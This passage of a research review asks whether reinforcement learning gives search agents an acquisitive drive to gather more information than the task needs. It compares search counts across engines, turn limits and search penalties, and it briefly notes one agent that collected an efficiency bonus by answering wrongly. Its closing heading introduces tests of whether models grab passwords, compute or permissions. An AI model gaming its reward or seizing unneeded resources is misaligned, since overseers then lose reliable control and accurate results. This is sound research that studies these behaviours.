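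One engine returned random passages regardless of the query. Another used BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks passages by how often they contain the query's words. The other two used E5, a model that represents queries and passages as lists of numbers, so it can match them even if they share few words. One of these compared the query with every passage, and the other used a faster approximate method that misses some matches.

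| Engine | Average recall | Average exact match | Searches during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0 | 0.241 | Soon almost none |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | Rise gradually |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | A moderate number |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | A moderate number |

Jin and colleagues show each agent's attempt at two questions. One asks which Hells Angel stabbed and beat someone at a 1969 rock concert. The agent trained with E5 searches once, finds an article about the killing of Meredith Hunter at the Altamont concert, and correctly answers Alan Passaro. The BM25 agent identifies the concert with its first search. Its next two queries, which are nearly identical, both return a passage about fossil insects named after the Rolling Stones, and it then gives a wrong name. The agent trained with random passages answers "Manson" without searching. On the other question,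 about a French film, only the E5 agent answers correctly. It searches twice, the BM25 agent three times and the random-passage agent not at all.

These agents started from the same model and earned the same reward for a correct answer. If outcome rewards created a general drive to search, the agents should have searched more with every engine as training went on, but they almost stopped searching with the engine that never helped. The agents using BM25 seem to have searched more to compensate for a weak engine, which may need several queries to find what a better one finds with a single query. Both results are consistent with agents learning to search as a strategy for completing the task.

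Another possible explanation for the BM25 result is that the agent searches until a passage seems to contain the answer. It would then search more with a worse engine whether or not the extra searches helped, and they didn't help in the two printed examples.

The random-passage result also doesn't rule out an acquisitive tendency. By Ngo and colleagues' argument, a model will learn to value gathering if gathering keeps earning reward, but gathering never earned reward in that run. The agent also had no search habit to lose, because its searches had returned random passages from the start of training. A better test would train an agent with a good search engine until it formed a search habit, then switch to a useless one.

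### Useless results and harmful results

It is also unclear why random passages made the agent stop searching. Jin and colleagues say the passages did not help solve the problem. But an outcome reward doesn't discourage searches that are merely useless, so the passages probably made correct answers less likely.

*Search-R1, Re-examined* (Jinyan Su, 2026) retrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with two broken search engines. One returned three random documents, which could mislead the model, and the other returned nothing. In all three runs with random documents, the agent went from about 1.1 searches per question to none within about 150 steps.

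Agents stopped searching when it lowered their reward. They did not learn to stop with the empty engine, where searching was useless but did not lower their reward. Several stayed near one search per question. A base model trained with PPO on Natural Questions went from about 1.1 searches per question to 3.2, and an instruction-tuned model trained the same way reached 4.5 before its output degenerated.

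The growth with the empty engine makes training curves harder to interpret, because those extra queries can't have found anything. In theory, the count should have drifted rather than risen steadily. Su attributes the rise to PPO's exploration, with nothing in the reward to push the count back down. Each search also gives the model another round of reasoning before it answers, which might help. However, the base model's most accurate checkpoint made only about 1.25 searches per question, so most of the rise apparently came after accuracy had peaked. The count may also overstate the number of turns, since a model can write several queries in one turn.

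This evidence comes from two runs, and most runs in this set of experiments eventually broke down. Still, an agent that sends more and more queries to an engine that returns nothing is not gathering information. A habit or a fault in the training process explains the growth in queries better than an acquisitive tendency does.

Searching can also fall to zero because training has gone wrong. In one *MultiAgent-OPD* run, the share of attempts without any search rose from 0.5% to 100% between steps 300 and 400, while exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. Jin and colleagues' random-passage agent doesn't seem to have failed in this way. Its average score of 0.241 is not far below the 0.276 that the same model reached in the Search-R1 project when trained without a search engine.

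### Switching engines after training

Jin and colleagues also tested the agents trained with BM25 and the two versions of E5 on search engines they had not trained with. Each agent answered questions with each of the three engines and with Google. The test had 512 questions, including some graduate-level science questions that searching barely helped answer. Across all 512, the agent trained with BM25 answered about 26% correctly with BM25 and 44% with Google.

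With BM25 as the search engine, the agent trained with exact E5 got about 29% of questions right, about 13 questions more than the agent trained with BM25, although a gap that small could be chance. The BM25 agent should have done best in this test if its frequent searching suited a weak engine. Jin and colleagues report only accuracy here. Search counts would be more informative, because they would show whether the BM25 agent made fewer searches once Google could find the answer right away.

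*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* does report search counts for a similar switch. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacks 295,331 documents that contain evidence for questions in three popular multi-hop datasets, so 3,321 of the study's 9,000 training questions had evidence that no search could find. The researchers made a second copy with the missing documents added, and trained Qwen3-8B on each copy with four methods based on GRPO: Search-R1's plain outcome reward, and GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO, which also give credit for individual steps.

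The Search-R1 agent trained on the complete copy averaged 1.72 searches when tested on that copy and 1.74 on the incomplete one, although its accuracy fell from 49.5% to 39.9%. The agent trained on the incomplete copy averaged 2.31 searches on that copy and 2.23 on the complete one. Switching the test copy changed each of the eight agents' averages by at most 0.08.

The trained agents kept searching at about the rate they had learned, as we would expect if searching were a habit. The averages could hide opposite reactions to missing evidence, such as giving up sooner on some questions and searching longer on others, but these are unlikely to have cancelled out in all eight agents.

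The effect of the training copy is much less certain. Training on the incomplete copy gave Search-R1 a higher search count, much as BM25 did for Jin and colleagues, but gave the other three methods lower counts. When the researchers dropped the unanswerable questions from training, Search-R1 instead searched more after training on the complete copy (2.11 searches) than on the incomplete one (1.72). A difference of half a search may therefore be just the usual variation between runs.

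*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine in twelve finished systems with a language model that writes one document for each query. The researchers could make these documents irrelevant, false or visibly untrustworthy. Each system answered 400 questions per condition, half from HotpotQA and half from a fixed-corpus version of BrowseComp, with up to 100 tool calls per question.

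They measured effort with a cost score that adds the tokens a system writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads, and 500 for each search. When they fully degraded the documents in one respect at a time, the average cost rose from 10,900 to 20,500. The systems reacted very differently:

- The cost of AutoRefine, a 3-billion-parameter agent, stayed at about 1,100, so its number of searches can hardly have changed.
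- Search-R1's cost rose from 2,800 to 5,200. Even if searches accounted for the whole increase, that would be fewer than five extra searches per question. When every document was irrelevant, its share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%.
- OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, at its high reasoning setting, used up its tool calls on 62.7% of questions when the documents looked untrustworthy, compared with 32.0% when they were sound.

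Search-R1 seems to have searched a little more and then answered anyway. This roughly fits a learned task strategy, although a good strategy would also include recognizing that the evidence was bad. GPT-5-mini was much more persistent, but it could not predict that the next document would be as poor as the last, and calls carried no penalty. An acquisitive agent might also have looked for other sources, but the test could not detect this because the systems had only one search tool.

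### Turn limits in training and testing

Changing the turn limit can show whether an agent benefits from extra turns. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Kalyan and Andrews (2025) trained Qwen3-14B to answer questions about five years of Singapore court judgments. The agent could search by keyword, search by meaning, or open part of a document. Training raised its accuracy from 53% to 85%, compared with 81% for OpenAI's o3 and 78% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model.

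The average number of turns rose from 3.7 to 6.2 even though a correct answer with proper citations earned more reward if it took fewer turns and searches. Such an answer earned between 1 and 2, saying "I don't know" earned between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earned less than 0. The reward gave some credit for finding the right documents before a wrong answer, which may have encouraged some searching. But a correct answer earned far more, so the extra turns probably gained more reward than they lost.

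Kalyan and Andrews then made each model answer after a fixed number of turns, from one to ten. Every model did better with more turns, but the original Qwen model stopped improving after six, while the trained model kept improving up to ten. The trained model had learned to get more out of the later turns rather than simply becoming better at everything, since it did worse than Gemini with fewer than five turns. This made extra turns worth taking, which is good evidence for a learned task strategy.

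A turn limit that is too tight can stop the agent from learning. Kalyan and Andrews trained another copy of the model with only two turns. The share of its rollouts that cited the correct document stayed between 10% and 15%, while in the unrestricted run it rose from about 40% to 85% over 300 steps. They attribute this to GRPO having too few successes to learn from. However, at a success rate of 10%, nearly half the groups of six rollouts would still contain a success. Two turns may also have been too few to answer most of these questions, whatever the agent learned.

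*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* trained Qwen3-8B with four turn limits. The table gives the average number of searches when the limit was the same in training and testing.

| | Limit of 4 | Limit of 8 | Limit of 16 | Limit of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1.72 | 4.00 | 2.51 | 5.40 |
| GiGPO | 1.62 | 1.42 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.96 | 2.16 |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.07 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 2.54 |
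| Search-R1 accuracy | 49.5% | 44.3% | 37.9% | 43.3% |

(The paper's discussion says that Search-R1 and IGPO made about eight searches with a limit of 32, but its own results give 5.40 and 2.16.)

The number of searches grew substantially only for Search-R1, and not steadily. Its accuracy was highest with the smallest limit, when it searched least. The same model could answer more of the same questions with fewer than two searches than with four or five, so the questions did not require most of the additional searches. According to the paper, accuracy was lower with larger limits because training on long rollouts is unstable. The paper also reports that eight searches are almost always enough for these questions, which makes the questions a poor test of whether a larger limit helps on harder ones.

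The researchers also changed the limit after training. The Search-R1 agent trained with four turns made between 1.7 and 1.9 searches per question whether the test allowed four turns or 32, so the four-turn limit had not been keeping it from searching more. Lowering the limit hurt performance much more. The agent trained with eight turns had come to rely on more searches than the one trained with four, and its score fell from 44.3% to 21.0% when the test allowed only four turns, probably because it often ran out of turns before answering.

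The prompt for these agents did not mention the limit. Su also trained agents with the limit stated in the prompt. For small instruction-tuned models trained with PPO, this cut the average number of searches from 3.98 to 1.80 after training on HotpotQA, and from 3.67 to 2.24 after training on Natural Questions. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 32.9% in the HotpotQA run but stayed at about 36% in the Natural Questions run. The searches that were dropped may therefore have been useful to the agent trained on multi-hop questions and mostly unnecessary for the one trained on simpler questions. Agents trained with GRPO had averaged only 1.1 to 1.4 searches, and stating the limit slightly increased that number. The change in the prompt seems to have moved all four agents towards two searches rather than teaching them when to stop.

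### The starting model

If a model rarely runs long searches, training may never reinforce them, even if they work. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three starting models under the same reinforcement learning: the original model, one trained to imitate ordinary search trajectories, and one trained to imitate unusually thorough ones.

To produce the thorough trajectories, software wrote a random plan of three to eight tool calls for each attempt. The plan began with a web search, and each later step was equally likely to search again or open a page. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, tried to answer the question while following the plan. It averaged 1.40 tool calls per question with an ordinary prompt and 2.05 with a plan, but it followed the plan only 28% of the time. Zeng and colleagues then inserted a short cue at the start of each reasoning step, such as a suggestion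 to consider another search. This raised the average to 4.36 calls and adherence to 77%. They kept only the attempts that ended in a correct answer.

Tool calls, measured at steps 20, 40, 60 and 80 of reinforcement learning, increased from all three starting points, but the two agents that began with few calls still made fewer at the end and were less accurate. The final count therefore depended on the starting point as well as the reward. This complicates the idea that training moves every agent towards the number of calls that earns the most reward. The two agents may have been stuck, or they may have needed more than 80 steps to catch up.

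The planned agent's extra calls helped overall. When Zeng and colleagues left out the cues, the final agent's score fell from 0.650 to 0.609 on multi-hop questions and from 0.510 to 0.472 on GAIA. But the score rose from 0.475 to 0.511 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that may depend more on reasoning than on finding facts. Lowering the turn limit from eight to six reduced scores on all test sets, though only slightly on GAIA.

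But the plans had random lengths, so they taught the agent to do more research by default rather than to recognise which questions need it. A search habit that a developer trains into a model before reinforcement learning can evidently survive it, especially if the extra searches often help. Long searches may also have persisted because Zeng and colleagues did not train the model against its behaviour in the 10% to 15% of rollouts that ran out of turns or tokens.

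Starting with a better reasoner does not necessarily help. Jin and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a reasoning model of the same size. The reasoning model struggled to write queries in the required format, so early in training it seldom searched and had few successes to learn from. Under PPO, it slowly learned to search, but its training collapsed under GRPO, and its average score was 0.100, compared with 0.420 for Qwen2.5-7B.

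The starting model also affects whether the agent adjusts its searching to the question. In Su's experiments, 3-billion-parameter base models averaged one search per question on both single-hop and multi-hop test sets. All the 7-billion-parameter models averaged 0.6 to 0.9 more searches on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones. This adjustment is consistent with a learned strategy for the task, whereas the smaller models seem to have learned to search once whatever the question.

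### Training questions and batch size

Jin and colleagues also varied the number of training questions from 1 to 10,000, using a 3-billion-parameter model. The model did not learn to search with one question, training was unstable with ten, and the model searched consistently with 100 or more. The smallest sets also produced the highest training rewards, probably because the model memorized the answers. A model trained on one question can earn the reward without searching once it has memorized the answer, so this result also fits a learned task strategy.

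Training on multi-hop questions raised the general rate of searching, even on questions that didn't call for it. Su found that models trained on HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset, made 0.1 to 0.3 more searches per question than models trained on Natural Questions on all six test sets, including the single-hop ones.

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* kept the amount of training roughly constant but changed how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw each question. With Search-R1's reward, the agent averaged 2.97 searches after five passes through 9,000 questions, 3.00 after three passes through 15,000, and 2.09 after one pass through 45,000. The paper also varied the batch size, the number of questions per round of training. With batches of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, the agent averaged 2.11, 2.98, 2.02, 2.88 and 2.99 searches, respectively.

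The batch-size results show no obvious trend, but the averages cluster near two and three. The limit of four turns seems to leave room for only three searches, since no agent with that limit averaged more than 3.00. An average of 2.99 would then mean that the agent made three searches on almost every question, including those from PopQA, which ask for a single fact. The IGPO agent averaged 3.00 searches after training with four turns, and still averaged 3.00 when the test allowed 32 turns.

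Searching exactly three times looks like a habit that formed under the training limit. An agent following a good strategy would search less on easy questions, and one seeking more information would presumably use some of the extra turns. The batch-size runs provide little evidence that the third search improved the answers. The Search-R1 agent averaged 2.98 searches with batches of 64 questions and 2.02 with batches of 128, and it answered 44.9% of the test questions correctly in both cases.

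## Unneeded searches, and training that puts a cost on search

An agent that searches three times on almost every question, however easy, is probably making some searches it doesn't need. Researchers can estimate how many by checking whether the agent already knew or had already found what each search was looking for. They can also subtract reward for each search during training, then measure how many fewer searches the agent makes and whether its accuracy drops.

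### How many searches are unneeded

The *SAAS* researchers trained an agent with a plain outcome reward and tracked its searches. The share of rollouts without any search fell to nearly zero by step 50. The share of searches that came after the agent had already found sufficient evidence rose throughout training and approached 50%. (The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided when the evidence was sufficient.)

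Meanwhile, the share of questions that the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. The main SAAS method counts a question as answerable without search if the model gets it right in at least two of four attempts with search disabled. These figures presumably use the same standard, which is loose. A question that the model gets right 40% of the time has a 52% chance of passing, even though a search might make a correct answer much more likely.

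The researchers also tested finished agents on seven question-answering datasets. Agents trained with GRPO and the plain outcome reward searched on 100% of the questions that the model could have answered from memory, on every dataset and with all three starting models. An agent trained only to imitate correct rollouts, some with searches and some without, searched on 52.5% of such questions, so the starting model alone does not explain why the GRPO agents searched by default.

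The researchers had the model answer each query without any documents, and counted a search as redundant if that answer matched what the search had found. By this measure, between 13% and 16% of the GRPO agents' searches were redundant. The measure counts only searches for facts the model already knew, so it misses repeated searches for facts the agent had just found.

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this way of checking queries and found that only 3.8% to 8.4% of searches were redundant in six agents trained without a reward for efficiency. Its abstract describes a reduction from over 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from earlier work that detected redundancy differently. In the paper's own tests, the agent that reached 2.3% was compared with one at 5.2%. The SAAS researchers later tested a 7-billion-parameter HiPRAG agent and found that 19.5% of its searches were redundant,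 so the same basic measure can give very different results depending on how researchers apply it.

### What the agent could have known

These measures all rely on information that the agent didn't have when it searched. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers 29.1% of the SAAS test questions correctly from memory, while the GRPO agent built on it answers 50.2% correctly with search. If the agent can't tell which answers it knows, it should search every time, since the reward doesn't penalize searching. Searching on 100% of known questions is therefore consistent with either a search habit or a learned task strategy combined with poor self-knowledge.

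Repeating a query to a fixed corpus returns the same passages, so it adds no evidence. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained agents with an exact-match reward and a limit of four turns, and flagged rollouts that repeated a query, wrote an invalid one or never searched. They flagged 23.4% of the rollouts from their 3-billion-parameter agent. The retrieved text contained the answer in 43.2% of the flagged rollouts and 64.5% of the others. Some of that gap probably reflects harder questions, since an agent is more likely to repeat a query when it can't find what it needs.

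In some of the flagged rollouts the agent searched too little, and Wu and colleagues found much more of this. In their six comparison agents, between 34% and 58% of the steps that relied on memory contained an error. They call this under-search, though searching would not have prevented every reasoning mistake. So an agent trained with an outcome reward can end up searching at the wrong steps, not just searching too much.

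DeSA, the solution from Wang, Wei and colleagues, first rewards the agent for gathering information. In this stage, a rollout earns 1 if the retrieved text contains the correct answer, regardless of the agent's final answer. After about 50 steps, the agent's accuracy dropped abruptly while its success at finding evidence kept improving. The second stage rewards only correct answers. It raised exact-match accuracy from 29.2% to 40.3% and cut the share of faulty rollouts from 14.6% to 7.0%.

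When the researchers switched to the second stage later, the agent took much longer to recover. Training an agent to gather evidence for its own sake can evidently make it worse at the task, and an outcome reward can reverse the decline. Wang, Wei and colleagues don't report how many searches the agents made, so we can't tell how much of the gathering persisted.

They also tried subtracting 0.2 from the first-stage reward of any rollout with a faulty search. With this penalty, only 5.1% of rollouts had faulty searches at the end of that stage, but the final agent averaged 34.7% accuracy, compared with 36.3% without the penalty.

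### Questions without an answer

Searching can do harm when the right response is to say that a question can't be answered. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing models, both without search and with up to ten searches per question, on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

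With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of responses that correctly declined to answer the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these changes in relative terms, as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss. Most of the loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly.

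Xie and colleagues say a model over-searches when, across many questions, further searches add cost but hardly any correct responses. They measured this by raising the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and stopped improving at around seven searches. As the limit rose, the model declined to answer unanswerable questions less often, and the cost per correct response kept rising.

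More reasoning had a similar effect. Moving o4-mini from low to high reasoning effort nearly tripled the study's token-based cost per correct response, from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point, and correct refusals fell by 1.2 points.

The study compares finished models, so it can't show that reinforcement learning caused the over-searching. But an outcome reward would plausibly encourage it. Natural Questions and HotpotQA have a reference answer for every training question, so an agent never gets a reward for admitting it doesn't know, but it might get one if it searches again.

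### Making every search cost something

The simplest remedy is a fixed reward penalty for searching. In *SAAS*, an agent trained with this penalty searched much less and was less accurate than one trained on the outcome reward alone. Training collapsed at around step 250. *SAAS* attributes the failure to the agent avoiding searches it needed, since the penalty applied whether or not a search was useful.

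Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, ran into a similar problem when they added a bonus for restraint to the reward for a correct answer. Their agent learned to collect the bonus by using few tools and answering wrongly. Their method, Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC), multiplies the two rewards instead. For PPO, the multiplier after *m* tool calls is

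$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

where *c* is the maximum number of turns. With *c* = 4, a correct answer earns 1 without searching, 0.87 with one search, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.50 with four. A wrong answer earns nothing however few searches it took.

Suppose an agent can't answer a question from memory but has a 10% chance of answering it after one search. Adding the rewards would give 1 for giving up without searching and an average of 0.97 for searching. Multiplying them gives 0 for giving up and an average of 0.087 for searching. With the hypothetical success rates used earlier to calculate the effect of penalizing searches, two searches would earn the highest average OTC reward.

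For GRPO, the method estimates the number of calls a question needs as *n*, the smallest number in any correct rollout for that question. Unless *n* is zero, the multiplier for a rollout with *m* calls simplifies to sin(*m*π/(*m* + *n*)). It equals 1 when *m* = *n*. If *n* is 1, a correct rollout with two searches has a multiplier of 0.87.

Wang, Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with the Search-R1 reward and with OTC. Using PPO, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent averaged 3.28 searches per question on Natural Questions, while the OTC agent averaged 1.04. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 44.9% for Search-R1 and 44.6% for OTC. The OTC agent gave the same answer with fewer searches on 86% of the questions. It answered 6.5% correctly that the Search-R1 agent had missed, and missed 6.9% that the Search-R1 agent had got right. The OTC agent was more accurate on the other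 six datasets, including five it had not trained on.

The reward may not account for all of the reduction, because Wang, Qian and colleagues also changed the prompt, telling the model to "make every search call count". The comparison agent's averages are also hard to interpret, because on two datasets they exceed the stated limit of four calls.

The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, lost accuracy when trained with PPO. Its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5% on Natural Questions, and it also fell on five of the other six datasets. With GRPO, the same model improved on all seven. The researchers report that OTC delayed a collapse in GRPO training, which may explain some of that gain. The smaller model's PPO results contradict a survey, *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), which describes OTC as reducing redundant calls without sacrificing correctness.

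Fang and Sun (*AdaTIR*, 2026) also argue that OTC sacrifices accuracy, because it penalizes tool use on hard questions as well as easy ones. Their evidence is weaker than OTC's own results on search. They cite a drop from 23.3% to 20.0% on each of two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Each drop is one problem, and the agents ran code rather than searching.

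### Making only surplus searches cost something

SAAS tries to penalize only the searches that a question doesn't need. Alongside the four attempts without search, the model makes four with search available. A question that passes the two-out-of-four standard counts as not needing search. If no attempt without search is correct but at least one with search is, the question needs it. Anything else counts as undetermined. The reward for rollout *i* is

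$$R_i = F_1 + \mathbb{I}[F_1 = 1]\,R_i^{\text{search}}$$

The indicator equals 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer incurs no search penalty. With *N* searches in the rollout, the search term is

$$R_i^{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} -0.05\,N_i & \text{if the question does not need search} \\ -0.05\,\max(0,\, N_i - N_{\min}) & \text{if it does} \\ 0 & \text{if undetermined} \end{cases}$$

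Here *N*<sub>min</sub> is the fewest searches in any correct rollout for that question. Suppose every rollout without search fails. Of the four with search, one succeeds after two searches, one succeeds after four, and two fail. *N*<sub>min</sub> is then 2. The two-search success gets a reward of 1, the four-search success gets 0.9, and the failures get 0 if their answers share no words with the reference. The GRPO advantages within this group of four are +1.10 for the two-search success, +0.89 for the four-search success, and −1.00 for each failure. The update therefore still reinforces the four-search success, but slightly less than the two-search one.

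Training starts with the answer reward alone and adds a reward term for search once accuracy stops improving. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the average number of searches rose to about 2.0 in the first stage, then dropped sharply to below 1.0. The F1 score dipped briefly and then held steady.

The order of the two stages mattered. When the researchers applied the search term from the beginning, the finished agent averaged 0.95 searches and 40.9% accuracy, compared with 1.13 searches and 45.8% for the normal method. The two agents searched almost equally often, so the accuracy gap probably came from how well they searched. The agent that had to limit its searches early had less opportunity to learn.

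The classification of which questions need search also has to be updated as the model improves. When the researchers classified the questions only once, using the untrained model, accuracy was 42.8%.

The table compares agents trained with and without a penalty for searching. The SAAS and AdaTIR rows show averages over seven datasets, and the OTC rows are for Natural Questions. The projects score answers differently, so accuracy is comparable only within a row.

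| Method and starting model | Searches, no cost | Searches, with cost | Accuracy, no cost | Accuracy, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAS, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.26 | 1.13 | 46.5% | 45.8% |
| SAAS, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.94 | 0.97 | 50.2% | 48.7% |
| SAAS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.21 | 1.25 | 53.6% | 52.8% |
| OTC with PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| OTC with PPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
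| OTC with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.70 | 0.99 | 39.9% | 44.4% |
| AdaTIR, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 30.0% | 31.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter SAAS agent lost only 1.5 points of accuracy overall, but it lost more on questions that require several facts. Its accuracy fell by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, while it stayed within 0.6 points of the GRPO agent's on the three single-fact datasets. The penalty therefore removed some useful searches as well as unneeded ones.

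The SAAS agent made almost two fewer searches per question than the GRPO agent, and roughly four fifths of that reduction was in searches that the paper's query-level measure didn't count as redundant. Multiplying search counts by redundancy rates for each dataset gives about 0.42 redundant searches per question for the GRPO agent and 0.05 for the SAAS agent. Many of the removed searches that the measure didn't count were probably queries about facts that the agent had already found, or queries that never turned up anything useful.

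The SAAS agent also seems to have learned something about when it can answer without searching. On TriviaQA it averaged 0.56 searches per question, so it must have answered at least 44% of the questions without searching. The untrained model gets 55.7% of TriviaQA right from memory, and the GRPO agent gets 73.9% right with search. At those rates, an agent that skipped searches on a random 44% of questions would be expected to score about 66%, but the SAAS agent scored 74.0%. Either it skipped searches on questions it could already answer, or it got better at answering from memory, and probably both.

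### Unlucky searches and wasted ones

The shortest correct rollout is a flawed standard because it may be short only by luck. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding the evidence, and the agent stops as soon as it succeeds. It will average two searches without wasting any. But the shortest of four such rollouts averages only about 1.07 searches, so nearly half of the agent's searches would count as surplus. If the training curve in SAAS is based on this standard, the figure approaching 50% could include many searches that were sensible at the time.

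Fang and Sun make a related criticism of OTC, whose GRPO version uses the same minimum. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses this minimum, with a tool score that shrinks exponentially as a rollout exceeds it. The method keeps the tool score separate from accuracy instead of combining them into one reward.

*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a paper on agents that work with images, analyzes failed attempts mathematically. It assumes that each properly aimed call succeeds with some probability, independently of earlier attempts. Under the paper's reward, a wasted call always lowers the total, but another attempt with a realistic chance of success is still worth making.

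A budget is more forgiving than a charge on every call. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains agents to use many kinds of tools, an agent with budget *B* receives

$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -\alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, n_{\text{calls}} - B)}{B}$$

If the budget is four, the first four calls carry no penalty and a rollout with six calls loses half of α. The budget is the number of calls in the reference solution plus some slack, so every task needs a reference solution. The penalty also offsets an incentive to make extra calls. Another part of the reward gives credit for matching steps in the reference solution, and an agent that makes more calls is more likely to match them by chance.

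HiPRAG gives a bonus for good decisions about when to search, rather than a penalty for searching. Wrong answers get no bonus. With the standard settings, a correct and properly formatted answer earns 1, plus 0.4 times the share of steps that involve neither a redundant search nor an error from memory. Such an answer therefore earns 1.3 if one of its four steps is bad, and 1.4 if none are.

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with PPO, HiPRAG averaged 1.75 searches, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1. Accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 59.3% for training without the bonus. Wu and colleagues then trained the same model with only half of the bonus at a time:

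| Bonus for | Accuracy | Redundant searches | Errors in steps from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Avoiding redundant searches | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Avoiding errors from memory | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from teaching the agent to avoid errors from memory. Discouraging redundant searches by itself made the agent slightly less accurate and more likely to rely on memory when its memory was wrong.

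The HiPRAG agent still searched too readily by the SAAS measure. In the SAAS researchers' tests, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 2.19 searches and searched on every question it could have answered from memory.

How far searches can be cut also depends on how many the comparison agent makes, which varies from run to run. Agents with 3 billion parameters trained on the Search-R1 reward averaged 1.00 search per question in Fang and Sun's tests, 1.47 in SAAS and 2.45 in HiPRAG. AdaTIR's 5% cut is much smaller than the others, but its comparison agent was already making only one search per question.

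### What a small price shows about the agent

If an agent searches on questions it could answer from memory, and half or more of those searches can be removed with little loss of accuracy, habit is a good explanation. Some of the extra searches may still reflect a learned task strategy, because an agent that can't judge what it knows has good reason to check.

In SAAS, the search count fell by more than half soon after the penalty began, even though a surplus search reduced the reward by only 0.05 and a correct answer earned 1. Such a fast drop under a small penalty is evidence against a strong, persistent disposition to search.

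But GRPO can magnify a small penalty, much as Nong and colleagues' training could magnify a small bonus for tool calls. Suppose all four rollouts with search are correct, using two, two, three and four searches on a question that needs two. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.90, and their advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. If the penalty for each surplus search were 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the advantages would be the same. When every answer is correct, the penalty alone determines the direction of the update, and the size of the penalty hardly matters.

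Fang and Sun call this a "sign reversal" because training makes a correct rollout less likely just for using more tools than average. AdaTIR therefore limits the effect of the tool penalty so that a correct rollout keeps a positive advantage when other attempts at the question fail. It also applies the penalty only to questions the model gets right more than 20% of the time.

In a test on mathematics problems, training without the limit became unstable near step 1,100. The agent averaged 0.33 code calls on AIME 2024 and 0.27 on AIME 2025, down from 0.90 and 0.97, and solved two fewer problems on the 2025 test. The agent trained with the limit averaged 0.50 and 0.70 calls, and solved two more problems than before on the 2024 test and the same number on the 2025 test.

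The strength of a penalty therefore doesn't measure how much the agent "wants" to search. A person who keeps buying something after its price rises shows a strong preference because they see the price, but these agents don't see the penalty. Training changes the model until it searches less, and small differences in reward can remove a habit just as they can start one. PPO avoids this particular amplification because it does not compare rollouts within a group, but OTC's penalty was larger to begin with, since a first search reduced the reward for a correct answer by 13%.

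Some evidence suggests that training removes the least useful calls first. AdaTIR's 7-billion-parameter mathematics agent went from 0.83 code calls per problem to 0.02 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, while its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, its calls fell only from 2.02 to 1.45. This is what we would expect if the agent had learned a strategy for the task, but AdaTIR's reward partly builds in the pattern by exempting the hardest questions from the penalty on calls.

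The reduction also lasts after training, when the agent is no longer rewarded or penalized. OTC's agents searched less on five datasets they had not trained on. This result does not rule out that the penalty only suppressed a persistent drive to search. The test prompts gave the agents no sign that the penalty had ended, so an agent with such a drive would have had no reason to search more.

These results don't show whether an agent penalized for searching would gather more than it needs by other means. The search agents in OTC, SAAS and HiPRAG had only a search engine, so they could not switch to an unpenalized tool. The agents in *Synthesize and Reward* had many tools, but every call counted against the same budget.

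## Direct tests of whether reinforcement learning produces acquisitive tendencies

Researchers can test whether training makes a model take passwords, computing power or permissions it doesn't need. They can give the model a chance to take such things, or ask what it would do if it had the chance, and repeat the test at several points in training.

### Sixteen checkpoints of OLMo-3

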